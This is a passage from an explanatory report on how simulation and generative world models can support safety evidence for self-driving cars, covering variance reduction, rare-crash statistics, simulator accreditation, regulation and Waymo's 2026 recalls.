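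In the best case, the correlation was 0.995. Even a perfect correlation would have cut the variance by only 85%, because there were 781 extra simulated drives. The 95% interval for the average distance shrank from about 8.6–12.6 to 8.8–10.4. The researchers calculated that reaching the same precision with real drives alone would have taken 807 scenes instead of 138.

NVIDIA cites the 83% as evidence that AlpaSim rollouts are realistic enough to improve real-world validation. That is fair for these scores, but the correlation of 0.995 is high largely because the scenes differ so much. Some roads were busy and others nearly empty, so the real distances had a standard deviation of about 12 (presumably metres) across scenes. A simulator that copies the scene reproduces most of that variation automatically. The remaining error is about 1.2 m, enough to turn a near miss into a crash.

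Gains were smaller for a measure more closely related to crashes. A second experiment used open-loop scores, which take little computation, to improve estimates of closed-loop scores in nuPlan, a public driving dataset and simulator. For the share of intersection scenes with a time to collision below one second, the correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores was only about 0.43. With 565 pairs of open-loop and closed-loop runs and 1,320 extra open-loop runs, the formula gives a reduction of about 13% in the variance of the estimate.

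When the correlation is low, engineers can train a small network to predict the real score from the simulated scores and features of the scene, then use its prediction as G. Across the two nuPlan scores shown, this raised the largest cut from 22% to 35%. But pairs used for training can't also be used in the estimate. For a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulated and real errors in following speed commands was 0.07, and the plain method cut the variance by 0.3%. A trained network raised the correlation to 0.62, but training it took 50 of the 200 pairs, and the variance fell by only about 6%.

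Developers often have data without matching pairs, such as road tests of an older policy. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) train a network on such data to predict the real score. They average its predictions over many scenes from the target traffic, then correct that average using a smaller number of real results. Using US results to help estimate a policy's path error in Germany reduced the estimate's variance by 15 to 20%. In a second driving experiment, results from five older policies helped reduce the variance by 38.4% for a sixth. The first experiment compared planned paths with recorded ones, and the second used closed-loop simulation in place of the road, so neither included new road tests.

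### Why fatal crashes benefit least

When the score is simply whether a drive ended in a crash, the correlation depends on the same quantities as the simulated crash rate q, namely the real crash rate p, the simulator's recall r and its false-crash rate f:

ρ² = (r − f)² p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))

This table shows the largest possible cut in variance for a simulator that finds 86% of crashes, as the model retrained on crash footage did when started half a second before impact:

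| Real crash rate | False crashes in 8% of safe drives | In 1% | In none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 14% | 54% | 86% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 7% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.008% | 0.07% | 86% |

As real crashes become rarer, false crashes in simulation increasingly outnumber the real ones it finds, and the correlation between simulated and real outcomes falls toward zero. Vista found 9% of crashes and generated false ones in 2% of safe drives, so the cut would be only 0.5% even if 1 in 50 real drives ended in a crash.

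The engineer also has to estimate the correlation from real crashes, and a few hundred pairs will probably contain none. If so, every real score is zero, and so is the estimated β. The formula then gives a crash rate of zero with no uncertainty, which is wrong. One or two crashes would produce a nonzero estimate, but it would depend almost entirely on those events.

Using a score that varies in every drive, such as distance from the lane centre, avoids this problem but doesn't answer the question. A simulator can predict lane position almost perfectly on dry roads in daylight and still miss a pedestrian at night. Luo and colleagues say their method estimates average performance and may not capture safety-critical failures. They also assume the drives are a random sample of the target traffic, but developers often collect the interesting or dangerous ones.

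### How many miles without a death

Without crashes to correct, the developer has to use the rule of three, the 3/n bound for failure-free tests, where n is now the number of miles driven without a death. The US had an estimated 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. To show that its rate is no higher, a fleet would need to drive about 3/(1.02 × 10⁻⁸), or 294 million, miles without a death. With one death, it would need about 465 million miles, and with two, about 617 million.

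Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, made the original argument for the research organisation RAND. With the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths, they calculated 275 million miles, which 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover. Other claims require far more:

- Estimating a death rate of 1.09 to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles, enough for 96 deaths.
- Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes about 11 billion miles.
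- If the fleet is only 5% safer, it takes 215 billion.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on a bell-curve approximation, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection doesn't affect the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from an exact formula, and it matters little for estimates based on dozens of deaths.

Fleets have grown since 2016. Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* that Waymo's robotaxis have driven 271 million miles without a driver. Even if nobody had died in that distance, the upper bound on the death rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, slightly above the current US rate. The US rate also covers motorcycles, lorries and rural roads, so the two aren't directly comparable. Waymo also collected these miles by operating a service, whereas a developer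 wants to know whether a new version is safe before releasing it.

The calculation ignores what engineers knew before road testing began. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher argues that it is more realistic to ask how much road driving adds to their earlier confidence. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a car's death rate is half the human rate, and otherwise expect it to be double. After 100 million miles without a death, they should be about 98% sure. Had they started at 50%, they would reach only 82%. Much of the final confidence therefore comes from the initial estimate, and if that estimate is based on simulation, the simulator's bias carries over into the result.

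### Near misses and milder crashes

Near misses and hard braking are attractive to measure instead of deaths because they happen so often. If a fleet has one near miss every 1,000 miles, 96,000 miles are enough to estimate the rate to within 20%. To convert that into a death rate, the developer has to assume that the ratio of deaths to near misses is known and stays the same for a new policy.

The assumption that hard braking indicates crash risk can fail in both directions. A policy that brakes for pedestrians who aren't there will often brake hard when it is in no danger. If a policy fails to detect a real pedestrian, it won't brake at all, so the worst crashes may have no hard braking before them. Developers have to compare hard braking with actual crashes to check whether it predicts them. Xiaomi compared late braking in simulation and on the road, and Luo and colleagues did the same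 for distances, but neither comparison shows that these scores predict crashes.

Milder crashes are a closer substitute for fatal ones. In Kalra and Paddock's figures, human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 70 for every death. A fleet therefore needs only 3.9 million injury-free miles to show that it matches that rate. Using injuries to predict deaths assumes that the ratio between them is the same for automated cars as for human drivers.

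Waymo's record offers some support for using milder crashes as a proxy for more severe ones. Over 220 million miles, its cars had 82% fewer airbag deployments than human drivers on comparable roads and 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, according to Quartz (2026). Both measures showed an improvement, though in this case the milder one understated it. But these figures come from one fleet on mapped urban roads, and the second combines deaths with serious injuries. In a single city, serious crashes are too rare for a reliable comparison. Waymo says human drivers would have had about 1.2 of them over the 5.4 million miles it drove in Atlanta. A fleet no safer than those drivers would still have a 30% chance of having none over that distance.

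Crash counts must also be compared carefully. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* points out that companies must report crashes but not mileage, and that the reporting rules for automated cars differ from those for human drivers.

### Staged tests and replayed crashes

On a closed track, engineers can create a dangerous situation as often as they like, with real cameras, brakes and tyres. But they have to assume that a dummy on a cart looks and moves enough like a person, and that the situations they choose cover the ones that cause crashes. Even after 20 successful stops in a row, the failure rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 stops without a failure.

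To turn a track result into a crash rate, the developer has to multiply it by how often the situation occurs on the road. Track tests can also supply paired real and simulated results that ordinary driving lacks. If engineers simulate each staged test, they can measure how well the simulator predicts braking for a pedestrian who steps into the road, instead of inferring this from how well it predicts lane-keeping. That measurement holds only for the staged situations.

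Another approach is to reconstruct real fatal crashes and replace one of the drivers with the policy. Waymo (2023) lists such reconstructions and collision-avoidance tests among its safety evidence, alongside its driving record. The replay assumes that investigators worked out the speeds and positions correctly, and that the other road users would have behaved the same way if the replaced driver had driven differently.

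Replays also include only crashes that human drivers had, so they miss any new crashes a policy would cause. Suppose a policy avoids 80% of the human crashes, which would reduce the death rate from 1.02 to about 0.2 per 100 million miles. If it also causes 0.9 deaths per 100 million miles in crashes that a person would have avoided, the total is about 1.1, and the policy is more dangerous than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock give crashes caused by cyberattacks as an example of such a new risk.

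### Sampling rare events more often

Importance sampling makes dangerous scenes more common in the test than in real traffic, then corrects for this by weighting each scene's result by p(x)/q(x). Here p(x) is the scene's probability in real traffic and q(x) is its probability in the test.

Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in one scene in 1,000, and the policy crashes in 1% of those scenes and in no others. The true crash rate is then 1 in 100,000. With ordinary sampling, reducing the standard error to 20% of that rate takes about 2.5 million simulated drives. If the tester makes the car ahead brake hard in half of the scenes, each of those scenes has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 in the estimate, and about 5,000 drives give the same precision.

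The reduction in drives depends on knowing p(x). If drivers actually brake hard in one scene in 500, the estimate is only half the true rate. This probability has to come from recordings of real traffic, because generative world models tend to produce too little variety to estimate it reliably. Importance sampling also doesn't correct errors in what happens after the braking starts. If the simulated car stops too quickly, 5,000 well-chosen drives give the same wrong estimate as 2.5 million random ones.

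The tester also has to guess which scenes are dangerous for this particular policy. Suppose one of the 5,000 drives ends in a crash in a scene where nobody braked hard. That scene has a weight of about 2, a thousand times the weight of the others, and raises the estimated crash rate from 1 in 100,000 to about 41 in 100,000. If the test never includes such scenes, it misses the crash.

Testers often make this guess with a simplified model of a car. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) warns that relying on a single model is risky, because the tested car may behave very differently. The paper combines several such models and adjusts the results with control variates built from ratios between the sampling probabilities. The averages of these control variates are known exactly, so testers need no extra drives to estimate them. The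 adjustment gets harder as scenes have more variables. Yang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates*, therefore apply it only to the most critical variables, and test the method on overtaking. A world model that generates whole camera images has far more variables than an overtaking manoeuvre. A tester would first have to reduce each scene to a few quantities, such as the gap between vehicles and the braking force, and would miss any danger those quantities leave out.

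## What a simulator must show before its results count as safety evidence

Engineers had to decide when to rely on simulators long before world models existed. They name one use, such as predicting stopping distances on dry roads, and collect evidence that the simulator is accurate enough for that use, rather than trying to show that it is realistic in general. They call this verification, validation and accreditation.

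### How engineers accredit a conventional simulator

Take a program that predicts how far a car travels under full braking from 50 km/h on dry asphalt.

Verification means checking that the program solves its own equations correctly. For a car braking from 50 km/h with a friction coefficient of 0.8, the exact solution is a stopping distance of 12.3 m. If the program updates the car's position ten times a second using the speed from the start of each step, it gives about 13.0 m, because it leaves out the slowing within the step. With 100 updates a second, it gives 12.4 m. An engineer can find and fix this error without testing a real car.

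Validation means comparing the program with real stops, which can reveal physics that the equations leave out. For example, if real brakes take 0.2 seconds to start working, the car travels another 2.8 m, and checking the code would not reveal that delay.

The engineer also estimates the remaining uncertainty. If the friction coefficient of dry asphalt varies between 0.75 and 0.85, the braking distance varies between 11.6 and 13.1 m. A simulated stop 3 m short of an obstacle is then good evidence that the real car would stop in time, but a stop 0.5 m short isn't.

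Accreditation is the decision, made by someone accountable for it, that the simulator is good enough for the stated use. It comes with a declared scope, for example dry asphalt, speeds up to 60 km/h and one type of tyre. Beautiful images don't guarantee accreditation, and a braking program could be accredited without any graphics.

### Why a generative model is harder to accredit

Engineers can test the parts of a conventional simulator separately, checking the tyre model on a track and the camera model against recordings. If the tyre model is accurate in those tests, it should also be roughly accurate for a swerve that nobody has driven, because the same forces apply.

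A generative world model that produces the car's motion as part of the video has no separate tyre model. The same network generates the braking, the lighting and the pedestrians, so accurate braking in a thousand recorded scenes is weak evidence that it simulates a swerve accurately. Retraining the network can also change all of these at once, whereas in a simulator with separate components, engineers can replace the tyre model without changing the camera model.

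Oefinger and colleagues describe an inversion of trust. Normally, engineers use a trusted simulator to test an untrusted policy. A generative simulator is itself an unproven learned program, so engineers have to test it before using it to test anything else.

A world model's scope is also harder to declare than a conventional simulator's. Designers choose which conditions a conventional simulator covers, but a world model's limits are statistical and depend on its training data. For instance, fast driving is rare in ZYT-World's training data, but nobody can tell from that alone whether a drive at 100 km/h is within the model's range.

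### Five levels of evidence

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels, which a world model has to pass in order:

| Level | What a tester may conclude | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L0: video quality | Nothing about safety | Realistic, stable video |
| L1: response to actions | The simulated world responds to the policy's actions | Generated drives that vary systematically with the commands |
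| L2: declared envelope | Results are valid within stated conditions and a stated horizon | Agreement with real behaviour inside the envelope, a limit on drift, and a detector that refuses inputs from outside |
| L3: attribution of failures | A failure came from the simulator or from the policy | Known signs of simulator failure and a procedure for telling the two apart |
| L4: agreement with reality | Within the envelope, a policy that does well in simulation also does well on the road | A measured correlation between simulated and real results |

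L1 is easy to pass, because a model only has to carry out the commanded manoeuvre significantly more often than chance. With eight possible manoeuvres and 400 clips, a model that carried out one command in six would pass.

L2 requires the simulator to reject a test it can't handle. One way is to train several copies of the model, run the same scene in all of them, and reject the result if their predictions diverge. But all the copies learn from the same recordings. If those recordings contain no crashes, every copy may predict that the van will stop, and their agreement would make the prediction look reliable. Conformal methods can also flag unusual inputs.

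For L3, Oefinger and colleagues suggest calibrating against records of real failures, such as moments when a safety driver had to take over. They don't give a full procedure, but engineers could start by replacing one part of the simulation at a time. If a simulated car hits a cyclist, they might repeat the scene with reconstructed images, then with a proper vehicle physics model, and finally on a track with a dummy. If the crash disappears when they change only the images, the generated images probably contributed. If the car also hits the dummy on the track, the policy has a real fault.

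### What remains unproven about the levels

The tests of Vista and Epona covered L0, L1 and the horizon part of L2. Both models passed L0 and L1. L2 also requires agreement with real behaviour and a detector for unfamiliar inputs. The tests left these out, so neither model has passed that level. The researchers point out that more computing power wouldn't supply the remaining evidence, which requires new methods and real-world data.

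Oefinger and colleagues derived the levels by analogy with conventional simulation. They say it is still open whether the levels are in the right order, whether they overlap, and whether passing all of them is enough.

L4 may not belong last, because the paired drives that show whether a simulator agrees with the road are also one of the best ways to attribute failures. If the same software fails in the simulated copy of a scene but not in the real one, engineers know to look for the cause in the simulator. In practice, a developer would probably collect evidence for L3 and L4 together.

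A correlation is also too weak for many safety claims, because it can be high even when the simulated failure rates are wrong, as in ProWorld's robot tests. Meeting L4 as written would let a developer rank policies, but stating a crash rate would also take limits on the size of the errors, which L4 doesn't require.

### Is the gap to reality immeasurable?

Oefinger and colleagues call the gap between a generative model and reality "immeasurable" because the model invents futures for which no recording exists. But they also ask developers to measure agreement with reality at the highest level they define, so they can't mean that the gap is always immeasurable. Researchers have already made paired comparisons that show when it can be measured.

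Some parts of the gap are easy to measure. Researchers at Toyota measured how much a generative model's images changed a planner's decisions, and researchers at comma.ai checked whether their model moved the view as far as they told it to.

The recording can also be made after the simulation. A developer can simulate a new policy, run it on a road or a track, and compare the results, as Xiaomi and several robotics teams have done with generative models.

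Nobody can measure what would have happened if a car had acted differently at a given moment. If a real car braked for a van, no recording can show how the driver behind would have reacted to a swerve. Conventional simulators also produce futures that never happened, but engineers trust them further from the recorded data because they have tested the simulators' equations. They have no such reason to trust a generative model that far.

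The gap between simulation and real roads can be measured for ordinary driving, though doing so is expensive. It is nearly impossible to measure in practice for severe crashes, because paired real and simulated drives almost never contain one. Staged events on a track can supply some of the missing data, but only for dangers that engineers think to stage.

### What regulators ask of virtual tests

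EU Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, contains detailed rules on simulation. A manufacturer that relies on virtual tests has to show five things about its simulator:

- capability: what it can model, and the risks of relying on it
- accuracy: how closely it reproduces real measurements
- correctness: whether its data and algorithms are sound
- usability: whether the people who run it have the necessary training and procedures
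- fitness for purpose: whether it suits this vehicle and these driving conditions

The manufacturer has to check the code, find out which inputs affect the results most, compare the simulator with physical tests, and estimate the uncertainty. This is essentially the accreditation procedure for conventional simulators, and some of it suits a world model badly. Checking a network's code reveals little about its behaviour, which depends on millions or billions of learned numbers. Finding the most influential inputs is also hard, because a camera image alone has hundreds of thousands of values to vary. The comparison with physical tests works the same way for both kinds of simulator.

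The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation on driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A UN official expects it to take effect in January 2027, AFP reports in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*. A companion global technical regulation is meant for countries such as the US, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

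The new rules require virtual testing tools to meet "strict credibility criteria" (UN News, 2026), but they are unlikely to set a maximum permitted error in metres. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the drafting group's co-chair said the texts rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring after release than on pass/fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the companion text, similarly describes a combination of track tests, road tests and simulation, with regular internal and external audits.

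According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a late amendment proposed for the companion text would require manufacturers to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations. This is close to Oefinger and colleagues' L2, which also requires the simulator to detect and refuse a test outside that scope.

Three standards cover related ground:

- ISO 34502 (2022) describes how to test automated driving on motorways and similar roads by working through defined scenarios. It helps a developer argue that its tests cover the foreseeable dangers.
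- ISO 21448 (2022) deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example when a car works as designed but its designers didn't anticipate a situation. Developers try to find unknown hazards and turn them into known ones that they can reduce.
- UL 4600, first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover. It also asks developers to justify the tools they rely on and to track safety indicators after release.

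None of these standards has criteria specific to learned simulators. Oefinger and colleagues conclude that the established methods for simulator accreditation and scenario testing, which assume a conventional simulator, also lack such criteria. They add that a 2024 IEEE white paper mentions world models as an emerging technology but sets no criteria for accepting their results.

The UN rules probably don't single out learned simulators. In University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), the safety researcher Siddartha Khastgir calls the regulation "technology neutral". If so, a learned simulator would have to meet the same credibility rules as any other, and each manufacturer and authority would have to work out how.

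More specific guidance may follow. UN experts are discussing when virtual tests could replace physical ones under other vehicle regulations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they have not yet settled the levels of credibility, how to treat uncertainty, or the safety margins. A UN reference document on AI is due in June 2027.

### What Waymo's recalls show about testing before release

Two recalls of Waymo's robotaxis in the first half of 2026 show that failures can get through a developer's tests. The company's expansion steps include closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

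The May recall covered 3,791 Waymo vehicles and concerned flooded roads. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes an empty Waymo that came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo had no final remedy when it filed the report, but it had used weather restrictions and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood.

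The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles that could enter closed construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the sequence of events:

1. On 11 and 19 April, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones.
2. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place to improve how the cars recognised and responded to closures.
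3. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.
4. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and began installing new software on 16 June. The cars started returning to freeways on 25 June.

The filing describes the defect as failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

The 13 entries took place on only three days. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place, so the entries are not 13 independent pieces of evidence. Likewise, a thousand safe trips past one well-marked construction site provide little evidence about the next site, and formulas that assume independent drives, such as the rule of three, would overstate the evidence for the fleet's safety.

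Rivers reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that after the June software update, Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California barred the company from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrections. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents and was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The circumstances may differ from those in the spring, so the update may have fixed one cause and left another.

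A recall over school buses raises the same doubt about whether fixes work. Waymo's field monitoring found the first case in September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on while the bus still had its stop sign out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. Waymo updated the software. Claims Journal reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the update had failed, because most of the known violations happened after it.

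The public evidence does not justify blaming these failures on Waymo's world model. In both the May and June filings, Waymo left the cause field blank and did not mention simulation. A public demonstration of the world model shows a flooded cul-de-sac, so Waymo could generate a flood, but no public record shows whether it tested this driving software on a flooded 40 mph road. In April, the car detected the water, so the mistake seems to have been its decision to drive on. A better image simulator might not have revealed that mistake unless someone had also defined driving on through the water as a failure.

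A July 2026 column on DoNews makes a similar point about the construction zones. A car may enter a closed area because it missed the closure sign, which is a perception failure, or because it saw the closure but gave priority to another hazard, which is a planning failure. The two need different repairs. The column suggests using world models after such an incident to rebuild the scene with different speeds, cone positions and surrounding traffic, and testing the repaired software on every version. Developers would also have to check that the repair hasn't made the car worse in other situations. The column cites research by Tsinghua University and the University of Michigan in which safety training improved driving in some scenarios and made it less safe in others.

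### A safety argument for one narrow claim

The following example is invented, but the calculations are real. A developer wants to make this claim:

*In daylight, on dry and mapped city streets, at speeds up to 40 km/h, version 12 of the driving policy stops without contact in at least 98% of cases in which an adult walks out from behind a parked vehicle at least 20 m ahead.*

At 40 km/h on dry asphalt, a car that starts to brake after half a second stops in about 13.4 m. That is 6.6 m short of the pedestrian, so the car could notice the pedestrian about 0.6 seconds later and still stop in time. The event lasts about two seconds, so errors have little time to compound.

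The developer uses a combined simulator in which a vehicle physics model moves the car, a script moves the pedestrian, and a generative world model produces only the images. The script keeps the pedestrian walking, so they can't vanish from the record or step back. The main uncertainty is whether the policy reacts to a generated pedestrian as it would to a real one.

| Step in the argument | Evidence |
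|---|---|
| 1. The simulated events resemble those in the city | Recordings of how people walk, what they wear and where vehicles park on these streets |
| 2. The simulated car brakes like the real one | Track stops at 20, 30 and 40 km/h, with the car empty and full |
| 3. The whole simulation predicts the remaining gap well enough | 157 staged events on a track, each repeated in simulation with the same software |
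| 4. The policy copes with a wide variety of events | 3,000 simulated events, drawn in the proportions found in step 1 |
| 5. The simulator is no less accurate for city streets than for the track | Real images of people stepping out in the city, compared with generated versions of the same moments |
| 6. The car detects when the conditions don't apply | Road tests of its checks for rain, darkness and unmapped streets |

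Suppose that in step 3 the simulator never overestimated the gap between car and pedestrian by more than 1.6 m. If the 157 events are a random sample, the developer can be 95% confident that at most 1.9% of similar events would have a larger overestimate, because 0.981¹⁵⁷ is just under 5%. Suppose also that all 3,000 simulated events in step 4 ended with a gap of more than 1.6 m. By the rule of three, the developer can also be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of such simulated events would end with a gap of 1.6 m or less.

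A real collision can happen only if the simulation error exceeds 1.6 m or the simulated gap is 1.6 m or less. The chance of a collision is therefore at most 1.9% + 0.1% = 2%. Each of the two figures has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the developer can be at least 90% confident in the 2% limit.

The developer needs the simulator here to extend the track result to thousands of other street scenes, not to reduce the number of track tests. Without it, 149 staged stops with no contact would support the 98% figure with 95% confidence, but only for the streets, vehicles and dummies available at the track. Extending the result makes step 5 the weakest part of the argument, because the calculation is valid only if the simulator's errors in the city are no larger than on the track. Comparing real and generated images can support that assumption but can't prove it. Dummies may also look different from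 people in the car's camera images, so a few hundred real recordings would be a useful check.

Step 2 helps engineers tell whether the brakes or the images caused the difference when a simulated stop doesn't match a real one. It adds nothing to the calculation, since the staged events in step 3 already include braking.

Even if every step holds, the claim falls far short of showing that the car is safe. If a car meets such a pedestrian once every 10,000 km, a 2% failure rate allows one collision every 500,000 km. The claim also does not cover children, cyclists, rain, night or anyone who steps out closer than 20 m.

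After release, the developer should save the sensor data from every such event, simulate it with the same software, and compare the two gaps. If the policy never detects a pedestrian and the car passes within half a metre of them, the car's log may show an uneventful drive, so a separate, slower detection program also has to search the recordings for these events.

The developer should decide before release which findings would withdraw the claim:

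- **Contact with a pedestrian under the stated conditions.** A 2% failure rate would permit some collisions, but no developer should wait for the statistics to accumulate. The claim is suspended until engineers know the cause.
- **Too many large errors.** Among 200 real events, the simulator should overestimate the gap by more than 1.6 m in about four at most, on average. If the 1.9% limit were right, nine or more would occur less than 2% of the time. This can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt.
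- **Several failures at one place or on one day.** These suggest a shared cause that the random sample missed, as with Waymo's construction zones.
- **Driving outside the conditions.** If cars keep going at 40 km/h on wet streets because the rain check failed, step 6 is wrong.
- **A change to the policy, the cameras, the brakes or the world model.** The paired tests apply to the combination that the developer tested, so version 13 needs its own.

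Repairing the software doesn't restore the safety claim, because the repaired software is a new version. The developer has to repeat the staged events with it, add the scene that failed and variations of it, and check that the car doesn't perform worse in events it used to handle. Regulators can impose the same condition. California's freeway restriction stays in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).
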